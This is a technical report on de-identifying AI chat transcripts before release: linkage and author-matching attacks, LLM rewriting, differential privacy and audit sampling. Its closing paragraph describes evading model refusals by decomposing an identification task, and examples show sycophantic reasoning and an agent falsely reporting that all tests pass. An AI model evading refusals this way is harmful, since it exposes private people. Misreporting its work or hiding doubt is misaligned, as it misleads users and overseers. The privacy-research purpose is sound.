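With "Eastmere" hidden, about 450 people in a country of 50 million adults would fit the pharmacist's job, age band and twins. Now suppose the pharmacist asks for a training plan after finishing a marathon, which is true of one adult in 50, and later for help with a letter in Portuguese to a grandmother, which is true of one in 100. By itself, the marathon chat fits a million people and the letter fits 500,000. If the details are independent, the expected number of people who fit all three chats is

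450 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.09

The pharmacist is therefore probably the only one. Marathon organisers often publish finishers' names, so the second chat also gives an attacker a list to search.

A link also means that one revealing chat can expose all the others. If each conversation has a probability q of identifying its writer by itself, the probability that at least one of n conversations does so is

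1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For q = 1% and n = 100, this is 63%. The average risk is probably lower, because some users repeatedly reveal who they are and others never do.

Ko and colleagues used Netflix film ratings to measure how much extra records help an attacker identify someone. They gave GPT-5 a few of one person's ratings and asked it to find that person among 1,000 anonymous rating histories. It succeeded 79% of the time with two ratings, 95% with four and 99% with eight. They had changed about half of the scores by one star and moved the dates by up to three weeks, so small errors in the data offered little protection. Chats are messier than ratings, and a real attacker wouldn't know that the person was among the 1,000.

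Removing part of a person's history still leaves personal information in the rest. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied complete ChatGPT histories donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A model found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. On average, a person's disclosures were split almost evenly between the two halves of their history, with 52% in the first half.

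The team then removed messages that explicitly stated details such as age or gender, and asked a model to infer those details for 1,057 users from the remaining messages. When the model was right, it had typically needed only the first 5% of a user's history for country or gender, the smallest amount tested, and 70% for age. It identified gender quickly partly because it tended to assume technical users were men, and two-thirds of the users were men. It misidentified half of the women as men. Short histories may therefore hide a user's age fairly well, but they hide country much less.

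### Matching conversations by author

If the company removes the codes, an attacker may still be able to tell from the text that some conversations came from the same person. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* for services that pass users' prompts to an AI company without saying who wrote them. In their test, the attacker is the AI company, which already holds conversations from some of the same people under their real accounts.

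The attack first turns the user's side of each conversation into a list of numbers. The numbers can be counts of short character sequences, which partly reflect spelling and style, or an embedding, which a model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The attacker then compares the anonymous conversation with every identified one and picks the author of the closest match, called the nearest neighbour. If that match is too weak, the attacker answers "none of these". The attack needs this option because many anonymous users won't be in the attacker's records.

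Two rates describe the result:

detection rate = known users with at least one conversation correctly matched / all known users

false acceptance rate = unknown users with at least one conversation wrongly matched to a known user / all unknown users

Suppose the anonymous conversations come from 80 people, 30 of whom are in the attacker's records. If the attacker correctly matches at least one conversation for 18 of those 30, the detection rate is 60%. If the attacker wrongly matches at least one conversation for 5 of the other 50, the false acceptance rate is 10%. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

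The team's benchmark, PromptAnonBench, contains over 175,000 conversations from WildChat and SWE-chat, both of which had already been scrubbed automatically. The team treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and earlier conversations as identified.

| | SWE-chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the benchmark | 146 | 25,357 |
| Known users to detect | about 30 | about 500–1,500 |
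| Detection rate at 10% false acceptance | about 50–75% | up to about 10% |
| Detection rate from random guessing | 5% or less | 1% or less |

The 50–75% figure for SWE-chat is the share of users with at least one correctly matched conversation, not the share of conversations matched. SWE-chat users averaged 27 conversations each. Developers often return to the same project, which probably makes their conversations easier to match even though the team removed file paths and project names. WildChat users averaged only seven conversations, and the attacker had far more people to choose from.

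As with the forum accounts, most matches could be wrong if few users are known. On WildChat, 1,000 known users and 5,000 unknown ones would give up to 100 correct matches and 500 wrong ones. Neither rate includes known users whose chats the attacker attributes to another known user.

The attack worked less well when the identified conversations were older. Adding more of them didn't necessarily help, because they also added more candidates.

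The detection rate changed little when one tool replaced names with placeholders and removed emoji and catchphrases, or when another rewrote every message in a formal style. Pham and colleagues suggest that a defence has to protect all of a user's conversations, since one correct match is enough. Changing the style also leaves the subject matter intact, and embeddings capture it. Even a method that made more than half of the SWE-chat conversations unusable left a detection rate of about 40–50%.

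Most outside researchers couldn't carry out this attack because they don't have identified chats to compare against, though one who works for another AI company might have them. Researchers could use public posts instead, but matching across different settings is harder. When Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users between film communities, they matched only 2.8% of them at 99% precision.

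An outsider could still try to group anonymous conversations by author without learning any names. Pham and colleagues scored this with BCubed F, which averages precision and recall separately over all conversations, then combines the two averages with the usual F1 formula. Suppose the pharmacist wrote four of the released chats, and the attacker puts three of them in a group with two chats by other people. For each of those three chats, precision is 3/5 because three of the five chats in the group are the pharmacist's, and recall is 3/4 because the group contains three of the pharmacist's four chats.

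The grouping methods scored about 0.45–0.6 on SWE-chat and 0.4–0.5 on WildChat, compared with 0.1–0.3 for simple baselines. Removing the codes therefore makes linking a person's conversations much less reliable, but not impossible. The team tuned these methods on conversations with known authors, so an outsider might do somewhat worse.

### Metadata

Metadata, the information stored alongside the text, can also link conversations. WildChat has no account names, but it includes a scrambled version of each user's internet address, along with language and browser settings. Pham and colleagues used these together in place of a user code. Hicke and Tomlinson used the scrambled address, but warn that it counts someone who changes networks as several people and counts people who share a network as one. These errors make such links unreliable for research, though the links can still help an attacker.

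Exact times reveal routines. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations users shared publicly, found a daily rhythm in message times after converting them to users' local time. A long history could show that the pharmacist works nights, or was awake at 3 a.m. every night for a week. Locations directly narrow down who the person could be, and a city recorded with every chat would also reveal trips.

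Deleting timestamps doesn't remove dates mentioned in the text. When Ko and colleagues' agent identified someone by name from ChatGPT logs, it resolved the remaining doubts by comparing when events in the chats happened with public career histories.

The language someone writes in is hard to hide without translating the text. Pham and colleagues left other languages out of their SWE-chat tests because so few developers used them that the language alone would identify people.

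The model version shows roughly when a chat took place, since companies release and retire models on known dates, but safety researchers usually need to know the version. Moore and colleagues couldn't establish which model nine of their 19 participants had used, and didn't have enough data to compare the two main models. Device type is usually easier to give up, unless the study concerns how an app's design affects its users.

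### Choosing how much to link

| Option | What it protects | What the research loses |
|---|---|---|
| One random conversation per user | There are no other chats to combine it with | Change over time, and the share of users who are ever affected |
| Short linked windows | Each history contains fewer details | Slow changes, and events outside the window |
| Fresh codes for each study | Recipients can't use the codes to join two datasets | Follow-up studies of the same users |
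| Coarsened times | Routines and dated events are harder to match | Short bursts of use and late-night use |

Ordinary random sampling doesn't guarantee one conversation per user. If the company releases one chat in 1,000, someone with 2,000 chats will contribute two on average, so the company has to set a limit of one per user. This limit gives occasional users as much weight as heavy ones, which matters because Hicke and Tomlinson found that differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger than changes within individuals. A broad label such as "active on more than 25 days" would restore some of the information about how much each person used the AI.

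Short windows suit studies of a crisis or a single project better than studies of dependence. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that a growing range of topics may be a sign of dependence, and found that its participants' range grew over time. A two-week window would probably miss that growth. Taking the first month from some users and the sixth from others isn't a good substitute, because researchers could mistake differences between users for changes over time, the error that the Copilot histories exposed.

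Giving each person a new code in each study prevents their records from being linked only if the studies use different conversations. If the same chat appears in two releases, anyone with both can match the text and combine that person's histories. The codes should also be random rather than calculated from account names.

The company can replace dates with day numbers counted from the user's first released chat. Researchers can still see the order of events and how often someone returns. They can't see whether use rose after a particular news story or model update unless the company adds the calendar week, which would also make it easier to match the chats to public events.

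For a study of dependence, the company might combine one-month windows, fresh codes and day numbers. It would then have to assess each linked month as a single record, both for the pharmacist and for Denise Farrow, whose job might come up in one chat and whose divorce in another.

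## Rewriting transcripts and generating synthetic ones

Removing names, splitting up histories and coarsening dates all leave the pharmacist's job, twins and disputed stock count in the text. A company that still considers the risk too high can rewrite those details, or use the transcripts to generate new transcripts about people who don't exist. Both methods can protect people better than masking does, but they can change the behaviour that researchers want to study.

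### Adversarial anonymisation

Software that searches for names and places can miss a clue that takes general knowledge to understand. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, give the example of someone who writes about walking over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but a model can work out that the writer lived in Glendale, which hosted the Super Bowl show where the shark became famous.

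Their method, adversarial anonymisation, uses this kind of guessing as a defence:

1. One model reads the text, guesses attributes such as the writer's age, job and location, and explains which clues it used.
2. A second model receives the guesses and explanations, and removes or generalises those clues.
3. The first model tries again, with access only to the new text. The loop repeats until its guesses fail or it reaches a fixed number of rounds.

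Suppose the company has already removed the names from the pharmacist's transcript. In the first round, the guesser describes the user as a hospital pharmacist in their forties with twins, and the rewriter changes this to someone who works in health care and has children. In the second round, the guesser still picks pharmacist because of the stock count, so the rewriter changes "a stock count" to "a record". In the third round, the guesser can't narrow down the job, and the loop stops. The message now reads: "I work in health care, I have children, and I can't lose this job. A colleague signed my name to a record I never made. Do I report them?" The rewriter also has to change the model's reasoning, which repeated most of these details.

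When Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 anonymise text without the guesses, five rounds gave less protection than two rounds of the full method and left the text less useful. But each round loses some of the original meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated how well the text kept its meaning at 0.79 after one round and 0.67 after three, compared with 0.47 for text masked by Microsoft's Azure tool.

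The rewriter should generalise without inventing anything. A prompt in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), adapted from the one Staab and colleagues used, allows "my husband and I" to be changed to "my partner and I" but not to "my wife and I".

The method also needs a capable model. *Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that sending private text to another company's model would itself be a disclosure. An AI company can use its own model, but a hospital or university may have only a small one. Duan and colleagues found that a small model removed harmless context and style until only a bland summary remained, partly because the guesser kept reporting imaginary clues or ones too weak to matter. They added a third role, an arbitrator, which rates each guess and passes on only the well-supported ones. *GRASP*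 (2026) instead trains a single model to guess, rewrite and judge how much of the meaning survives.

### False details, useful details and structure

Even after a rewriter generalises a personal detail, an attacker may still guess it correctly. *IncogniText* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2024) misleads the attacker with false clues instead. The rewriter is given a false value, such as a low income for someone on a middle income, and adds hints towards it until the guesser gets the answer wrong. One round was enough for more than 80% of the test texts.

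An attacker who knows the method can sometimes recover the real details from the false ones. If the software always implied the opposite of a user's real sex, for example, the attacker could assume the reverse. False details can also mislead researchers. If the pharmacist became a hotel accountant, different rules would apply to reporting the forged stock count, and a researcher would judge the model's advice by the wrong rules.

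RUPTA, from Yang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Robust Utility-Preserving Text Anonymization Based on Large Language Models*, checks usefulness as well as privacy. One model makes K guesses at the person's name. The privacy score is the position of the right name in that list, or K + 1 if it isn't there. Another model scores how well the text still supports a chosen task, which in their test was working out a celebrity's occupation. Version A of the text beats version B if

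privacy(A) > privacy(B), or privacy(A) = privacy(B) and usefulness(A) > usefulness(B)

The software therefore rewrites the text until the right name is no longer on the list, and only then tries to make the text more useful while keeping the name off. A company could replace the occupation task with a test for sycophancy. But it would have to choose the research question before rewriting, and the rewritten text might be useless for a different question.

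Lim and Kim (2026), in *Anonpsy*, change the story of a psychiatric case while preserving its structure. Their software turns the case into a graph of symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and past history, with the timing of each and the links between them. It then alters details such as the patient's age, test results and the situations in which symptoms appeared, within limits that keep the diagnosis plausible. A language model writes a new case from the altered graph. The graph helps prevent errors common in ordinary rewriting, such as turning delusions of persecution into delusions of grandeur.

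Five psychiatrists read ten original cases and then rated the rewritten versions for re-identification risk, from 1 to 5. The average was 1.54 for Anonpsy and 2.80 for a careful rewrite by the same language model without the graph. No Anonpsy case scored above 3. Only one received a 3 from two raters, and it involved Lyme disease, a diagnosis rare enough in psychiatry that clinicians might remember the patient by it. In a separate test on ten other cases, psychiatrists' diagnoses were about as accurate with either rewrite as with the original.

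The raters had just read the originals, so they were a good stand-in for colleagues who know a patient's story, but they didn't search for anyone. The cases also came from a published teaching collection, which is tidier than real notes. To adapt the method to AI transcripts, a company would need a graph with different contents, such as what the user told the model, what the model's tools returned and the claims in the output that followed.

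### How much protection rewriting gives

| Study | Method | Text | What the attacker looks for | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staab and colleagues | Adversarial anonymisation | Reddit comments | Personal attributes | 87% | 42% |
| Xin and colleagues | Adversarial anonymisation | WildChat conversations | The right conversation, given three facts from it | 97% | 65% |
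| Frikha and colleagues | False attributes | Invented online conversations | Personal attributes | 71% | 7% |
| Yang and colleagues | RUPTA | Celebrity biographies | The person's name | 100% | 53% |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the texts, attackers and goals differ. When Yang and colleagues ran three of the methods on the same biographies, adversarial anonymisation hid names about as well as RUPTA, but RUPTA kept the occupation clearer (96% accuracy against 92%). The false-attribute method left 58% of the celebrities identifiable and had the lowest occupation accuracy, at 88%. Excellent results at hiding someone's age or income may therefore not carry over to hiding their identity.

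The 42% for Reddit comments overstates the risk of identification. After three rounds, the attacker could still name the right country 46% of the time but the right city only 1.3% of the time, and knowing the city narrows the search for a writer far more than knowing the country. Some correct guesses also relied on stereotypes, such as assuming that someone writing about lipstick was a woman.

The 65% figure for WildChat is more worrying for transcripts. Adversarial anonymisation protects only the attributes on its list, and an acquaintance may know something about the person that is unlikely to be listed, such as an accusation of forgery.

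None of the attackers in the table could search the web. Wen and Li note that earlier tests of all three methods share this limitation. In their own test, most attackers could search the web, and many people remained identifiable despite the false details. The table therefore probably overstates how well these methods would protect people in a public release. Rewriting also did little to stop Pham and colleagues from matching chats by author.

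### Differential privacy

A better model or a search engine could change any of these results. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on what a release can reveal, and the limit holds for every attacker, whatever else they know.

Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra unit, such as one user's chats. A randomised method M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs S,

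P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Adding or removing the user's chats can therefore change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. Epsilon (ε) is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. Many practical methods also add a tiny number δ to the right-hand side, which slightly loosens the limit.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the pharmacist's chats are in the dataset. After seeing the release, the attacker's estimate can rise to at most

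e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

That is 52.5% for ε = 0.1, 73% for ε = 1 and 95% for ε = 3. At ε = 64, e^ε is a 28-digit number, so the limit rules out almost nothing. These are worst cases, and a real attacker may learn much less.

One way to use differential privacy is to rewrite each transcript separately. DP-BART, which Frikha and colleagues used as a comparison, converts a text into numbers, limits their size, adds random noise and turns the result back into words. But D and D′ are now any two texts. With a small ε, the pharmacist's message would have to produce nearly the same range of outputs as a request for a soup recipe, so almost none of its meaning could survive.

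Even very large privacy budgets didn't solve this. At ε = 1,000, where the formal guarantee is already worthless, DP-BART reduced the attacker's accuracy from 71% to 28%, but the added noise meant that the output scored only 7% for word overlap with the original and had largely lost its meaning. At ε = 2,500, the overlap was 93%, but the attacker's accuracy was back up to 62%.

### Synthetic transcripts

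Generating new transcripts is more promising than rewriting the originals, because the new ones can reflect patterns shared by many users instead of preserving each person's text. The company trains a language model on the original transcripts, limits how much any one example can change the model at each step, and adds noise to the changes. The model then writes new transcripts, and the privacy guarantee covers all of them, however many it writes.

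Xin and colleagues tried this on WildChat and scored how closely the new chats matched the original mix of conversation types. An even spread across the types would score zero.

| Privacy budget | Match to the original mix | Writing quality (1 = very poor) |
|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.63 | 3.28 |
| ε = 1,024 | 0.45 | 1.86 |
| ε = 64 | 0.06 | 1.86 |
| ε = 3 | −0.46 | 1.63 |

With ε = 3, the only one of these privacy budgets that offers a meaningful guarantee, the generated mix was further from the true mix than an even spread would have been. A medical record generated with the same budget described a patient in good health with no abnormalities, then reported tenderness across the back and limbs and a growth in the abdomen.

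On WildChat, adding noise cut the share of information an attacker could recover only from 17% to 12%, because the synthetic chats revealed little even without it. On medical records, the share fell from 48% to 10% at ε = 1,024, so noise can help in practice even when the formal limit is meaningless. Xin and colleagues used GPT-2, a small and very old model, and a newer one would probably write much better.

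The main problem with synthetic transcripts for safety research is that the generator also writes the assistant's replies, and better writing would not solve this. If the generator flatters users more than the original model did, a researcher who counts flattering replies will be measuring the generator rather than the original model.

A better use of synthetic text is to generate only the users' messages and send them to the model under study. The model's replies are then real, although the circumstances are invented. This could show whether the model tends to support accusations it can't check, but not how often it did so with real users or what happened to those users afterwards.

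### Whose data the guarantee covers

A value of ε can be interpreted only once the company says what counts as one unit. If the unit is a conversation, ε = 1 limits the effect of each conversation to a factor of e. If the pharmacist has 100 conversations in the training data, those limits multiply to e^100. To give the pharmacist a meaningful guarantee, the company must treat all of one user's chats as a single unit or cap how many it uses. Similarly, if a rewriting method protects single words with ε, the guarantee for a whole 200-word message weakens to 200ε.

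Third parties are harder to protect. Suppose five people at the Eastmere pharmacy complain to the chatbot about Denise Farrow. With a guarantee of ε = 1 per user, one user's chats can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, but the limit for all five users' chats together is e^5, or about 148. The same problem can arise with agent logs if several developers' sessions contain the same customer's record. A company that publishes differentially private summaries of chatbot use also has to choose the unit its guarantee protects, such as a chat or a user.

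### Measuring what alteration destroys

Clinical notes provide some of the best evidence of how de-identification damages text. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025), a computer scientist and a physician judged whether wrong redactions had changed anything clinically relevant. They reviewed 500 of these errors by each of three tools on each of two sets of notes.

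On referral letters, 18% of the wrong redactions by Llama 3.3, a general language model, changed clinically relevant information, compared with 3% and 4% for two older systems. On discharge summaries, the share ranged from 50% to 89%. Physicians rated between 68% and 87% of the clinically relevant changes as high-impact.

A larger share of Llama's errors were harmful (18%, against 4% for the older system), but Llama made far fewer errors in the letters. It wrongly removed 2,404 tokens, while the older system wrongly removed 18,485. Multiplying the error counts by the rates gives roughly 430 harmful removals for Llama and 810 for the older system.

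Aghakasiri and colleagues also tested an automatic measure that predicts diagnosis codes from a note before and after de-identification and compares the predictions. It matched human judgements poorly, partly because removing a patient's job or family history rarely changes the diagnosis. A general score for how well a rewritten transcript keeps its meaning could also miss important losses. For example, it could give a high score to a rewrite that changes an agent's "I think the tests pass" to "the tests pass", even though this removes the agent's doubt.

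Other kinds of evidence survive redaction well. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of AI agents whose contributions end up in a single text. The researchers made each agent's word choices follow a faint statistical pattern set by a secret key, so that an auditor with the keys could work out which agent wrote each passage. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders barely affected the auditor's accuracy in seven of nine settings and reduced it slightly in the other two.

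The method works only if the company adds the pattern as the agents write, and it shows who made a claim but not whether the claim was true. Heavier changes to the text also make the method less accurate. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with text that lacked the pattern.

In another of their tests, removing agents' names did far more harm than using placeholders. Without the hidden pattern, a model's success rate at identifying the agent responsible for a failure fell from 54% to 4%. A company can easily avoid this drop by keeping labels such as "Agent 2", which don't identify any person.

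### What survives a paraphrase

| Research question | What a paraphrase must preserve |
|---|---|
| What do people use the model for? | The general subject and task |
| Did the model refuse a request? | The request and the decision |
| Did the model agree with the user too readily? | The evidence it had and how confident it sounded |
| Was the reply harmful? | Details that affect the harm, such as a dose or a child's age |
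| Did an agent disobey or lie? | The exact instruction, commands, tool results and claims |
| Does a particular prompt defeat the safeguards? | Every character of the prompt |

Paraphrased text is usually good enough for answering the first two questions. Whether it is good enough for the middle two depends on which details the rewriter leaves unchanged. The last two require the exact original wording, because a small change can reverse the answer.

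If an agent runs three of forty tests and tells the user, "All tests pass," a rewriter that changes this to "The tests I ran pass" turns a false statement into a true one. A rewriter can also remove important context. If a parent asks about medicine for a four-year-old and the model gives an adult dose, changing the child to "a family member" hides why the reply was dangerous. Language models also often insert sympathetic phrases when rewriting, such as "You're right to be upset", which a researcher might count as flattery by the original model.

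How useful the pharmacist's transcript remains depends on which parts the company rewrites. The version from the adversarial loop still supports a study of sycophancy if it keeps the model's reply, "Yes, report your colleague. This is clear misconduct", and this part of its reasoning: "I have one side of this and can't tell if it's true. They're upset, so I'll back them." If a rewriter changes the last sentence of that reasoning to "They're upset, so I'll be supportive", the model seems merely kind. If it softens the reply to "This sounds like misconduct", the reply contrasts less with the model's private doubt.

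The company should therefore rewrite the user's identifying details but keep the model's own words wherever it can, replacing only the parts that repeat those details. It should also mark every altered passage so that nobody quotes the rewriter's words as the model's. A researcher can then study how the model hid its doubts. But "a record" in "health care" is too vague to show whether reporting Farrow was good advice, and judging that requires the original text.

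## Testing a set of transcripts before release

Suppose the company has scrubbed and rewritten 100,000 transcripts, including the pharmacist's, and thinks they are ready for outside researchers. Most recall figures for its tools come from hospital notes and invented text, so they say little about how many identifiers remain in these particular transcripts. The company has to test the set itself, in a way that an outsider could check afterwards:

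1. Before anyone sees a result, write down the adversary, the highest acceptable leak rate and what counts as failure.
2. Mark the identifiers in a random sample of the original transcripts, and measure the pipeline's recall by type of identifier, language and user group.
3. Read a random sample of the scrubbed transcripts for surviving identifiers.
4. Read a targeted sample of the transcripts most likely to hurt someone.
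5. Attack the scrubbed text by trying to name the people in it.
6. Record the results, the decision and a date for retesting.

If the set fails and the company changes its pipeline, it needs to test fresh samples. Retesting the old ones would only show that it had fixed the leaks it already knew about.

### Measuring recall on the company's own text

Douglass, Clifford and colleagues (2004), in *Computer-Assisted De-Identification of Free Text in the MIMIC II Database*, used a standard formula to decide how many identifiers they needed in a test set of nursing notes:

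N = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / E)²

The required sample size is n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E², where p is the expected recall, E is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. E was 0.03 so that the test could tell 90% recall from 93%. With the most cautious value of p, 0.5, the formula gives a sample size of 1,068.

The 1,068 is a count of identifiers, not transcripts, and the company needs about that many for each type or language it wants to measure this precisely. Some types are rare. *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* tested a tool on 5,042 reports of drug side effects, which contained only 179 words from people's names. At that rate, the company would have to read about 30,000 reports to find 1,068 name words. The tool found 94% of the name words longer than three characters, but 75% of the shorter ones.

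Douglass and colleagues dealt with the rarity of some identifiers by adding uncommon and difficult ones to 119 of their 2,646 notes. The company could do the same with invented names, but it should report the results for those names separately, because they don't reflect what users type.

The organisation releasing the transcripts should also publish the number of identifiers behind each recall figure. In *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)*, recall was at least 92% for names, addresses and phone numbers, but about 61% for hospitals and early learning centres. The sample included 17 early learning centres, so the true recall for them could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%.

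Recall by user group is harder to measure. Palacios and colleagues couldn't compare groups of patients because the details that would define the groups were themselves identifiers, and nobody had extracted them. An AI company could have its annotators record such details in a separate internal table. It could also replace the names in the sample with names from other traditions and rerun the pipeline, much as Zambare and colleagues did with discharge summaries.

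### What human reviewers miss

All of this depends on people noticing identifiers, and they miss more than one might expect. Douglass and colleagues had 11 clinicians mark identifiers in the nursing notes, with three reading each note independently. Another clinician settled disagreements, and software searched for identifiers the readers had missed.

| Clinicians reading each note | Lowest recall | Average recall | Highest recall |
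|---|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 81% | 94% |
| Two | 89% | 94% | 98% |
| Three | 98% | 98% | 99% |

If the clinicians' mistakes had been unrelated, two average readers would have found 96% of the identifiers between them, and three would have found more than 99%. They did slightly worse because some identifiers are hard for everyone to spot. The software found about 2% that all the readers had missed, although it also marked a lot of ordinary text. A company should therefore use at least two readers and detection software.

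The readers can work independently or one after the other. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, which describes a collection of 2,100 Australian pathology reports, found that having a second reader review the first one's marks saved time with no significant loss of quality. But the company can't tell how often its readers disagree unless they mark at least part of the sample independently.

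Reviewing chats by hand takes a manageable amount of time. *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* (Neamatullah, Douglass and colleagues, 2008) reports that clinicians reviewed about 18,000 words an hour. At that speed, one reader would need about 170 hours for 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 words each. Agent logs can be many times longer than chats.

Looking for survivors in scrubbed text is a different task, and there is less evidence about how well people do it. Neamatullah and colleagues gave 14 reviewers about 130 scrubbed notes each and offered a reward to whoever found the most missed identifiers. The reviewers found 27 per 100,000 words. Judging by their earlier notes, the team expected the original text to contain 474 per 100,000 words, so they estimated recall as

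1 − 27/474 ≈ 94.3%

This assumes that the reviewers noticed every identifier left in the text. If they noticed only 81%, the average for a single clinician in the earlier task, then about 33 identifiers per 100,000 words actually remained, and recall was 93%.

The company can test how well its reviewers catch leaks by planting some. It might hide 100 invented identifiers in the scrubbed sample, in forms that detectors tend to miss, such as a misspelt surname in lower case or a user name in a file path. If the reviewers flag 90, the company can assume that they notice about 90% of real leaks of that kind. If the pipeline used surrogates, reviewers also need the original text beside the scrubbed version, because otherwise they can't tell a real name that was missed from an invented one.

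### How many leaks a clean sample can hide

Suppose the reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no leaks. If a share p of all the transcripts contain a leak, the chance that n random ones are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For n = 3,000, the bound is 0.1%, or up to 100 transcripts in a release of 100,000, though the true number may well be zero.

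Epidemiologists have the same problem when they try to show that a population is free of an infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that absolute proof would require testing every individual with a perfect test. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions with disease surveys* gives a formula that allows for tests that miss cases and for tests that raise false alarms. False alarms needn't affect the company's result, because it can check each suspected leak against the original transcript. If reviewers notice a share s of leaks, the bound becomes

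p ≈ 3 / (n × s)

With s = 90%, this is 3 / 2,700, or about 0.11%. The table gives the upper bound for a release of 100,000 transcripts, based on a sample of 3,000.

| Share of leaks that reviewers notice | Bound if they find no leaks | Bound if they find one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 transcripts | 158 transcripts |
| 90% | 111 | 176 |
| 81% | 123 | 195 |
| 63% | 159 | 251 |

Finding a single leak raises the upper bound on the leak rate more than using mediocre reviewers does. The company should therefore decide in advance how many leaks it will tolerate, since it may be tempted to explain one away afterwards. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes such a method, in which a population passes if the number of positive tests does not exceed a set cut-off. To allow one leak and still claim a rate below 0.1%, the company would need to read about 4,700 transcripts,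 even with perfect reviewers.

The calculation works only if the sample is random and the transcripts are independent. If 3,000 transcripts come from 300 heavy users, the company learns much less from them about everyone else. If the release links each user's chats, the company should sample users and count anyone with a leak anywhere in their history as one exposed user.

A bound for the whole release also may not hold for small groups within it. If only 60 of the 3,000 transcripts are in Portuguese and all 60 are clean, up to about 5% of the Portuguese transcripts in the release could still contain leaks.

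### Rare and severe cases

Suppose 20 of the 100,000 transcripts name a child who has been abused. A sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including any particular one of them, so the chance that it includes none is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

The reviewers usually wouldn't see the transcripts that could do the most damage. The company has to search for them, for example by having a model flag conversations about children, crimes, rare diseases, accusations against named people, or events that reached the news.

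Some transcripts can identify a person without containing anything that a list of identifiers would cover. Neamatullah and colleagues give the example of a note saying that a tornado blew away the patient's trailer the night before Christmas. A reader could work out the date and might find the patient's name in a news report. The targeted sample should also include people with large public footprints, since agents identified far more professors than actors in Wen and Li's tests.

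If the model flags 2,000 transcripts, the company could read all of them and take its random sample of 3,000 from the other 98,000. It should report the two results separately, because a high leak rate among the flagged transcripts would overstate the rate for the whole release, and a low rate in the random sample would not rule out a few very harmful leaks.

Leaks also differ in severity. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) point out in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* that a leaked "James" probably wouldn't identify anyone in the UK. Leaking "Denise Farrow" next to an accusation of forgery would be much worse. A sensible rule might tolerate a few isolated common first names but reject the whole set if even one full name is attached to an accusation.

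### Attacking text without an answer key

After checking for surviving identifiers, the company also needs to try to identify people from the transcripts. It can verify its guesses only if someone knows who those people are, and there are three practical ways to arrange that.

Volunteers can let testers try to identify them from their real conversations, then say whether the testers were right. This gives the most realistic evidence, but people who volunteer may have less to hide than other users, and there will probably be few of them. If testers identify none of 100 volunteers, the same methods could still identify up to 3% of similar users.

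The company can also plant transcripts whose authors it knows, such as conversations that paid participants hold with the chatbot about their own lives and work. Some of these should be easy to identify, such as one in which a scientist describes a published paper. If the testers miss even those, their failure to identify people in the real transcripts is very weak evidence that those transcripts are safe to release. The company has to prevent testers from simply looking up the answers, as Wen and Li did by blocking results from the Reddit forum where their subjects had introduced themselves. It should also keep the planted transcripts private so that it can reuse them.

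Finally, a separate team inside the company can check the testers' guesses about real users against account records. The testers would submit names, and the team would tell them only how many were right. Some accounts have no real name attached, so the company would have to report some guesses as unverifiable. Denise Farrow has no account record, but the team can check a guess about her against the original transcript.

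### What to give the attackers

The testers should have the resources the company assumed its adversary would have. For a public release, that means the strongest available models, web search and the other public sources in Anthropic's threat model. The testers should also try models whose weights anyone can download.

The number of people a test identifies depends on how much effort it allows. Wen and Li allowed ten searches per transcript, with up to 15 pages from each. Within those limits, GPT-5 Mini identified 25% of people at its lowest reasoning setting and 39% at a high one. A company could run a cheap attack on thousands of transcripts, then have skilled investigators spend a day on each of the few that seem most likely to be identifiable, since a journalist or an estranged partner might spend at least that long on one person.

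Testers need private knowledge about a user to imitate an acquaintance of that user. For example, the company could tell them that a colleague at the Eastmere pharmacy has twins and recently argued about a stock count, then see whether they can find that colleague's transcript.

The test can itself expose people. For example, searching for a hospital pharmacist with twins and a disputed stock count sends those details to a search provider. Testers should therefore work under confidentiality agreements, use a provider that doesn't keep queries, and start with the planted transcripts.

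### Reporting the attack

Wen and Li sort each answer into one of four outcomes: the correct name, a wrong name, a description without a name, or no candidate at all. The company should add refusals as a fifth. Suppose testers attack 500 transcripts with these results:

| Outcome | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Correct name | 10 |
| Wrong name | 15 |
| Description only | 75 |
| No candidate | 280 |
| Refusal | 120 |

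The attack identified 2% of all the people and 2.6% of the 380 whom the model tried to identify. Only 40% of the names it proposed were correct. Reporting only one of these figures could mislead readers.

A model's refusal to identify a participant isn't evidence that the transcripts are safe to release, because another model might comply. Wen and Li also got around refusals by never stating that goal. They had a model work out what public records someone in the participant's profession might have, extract matching details from the interview, and search for works that fit.

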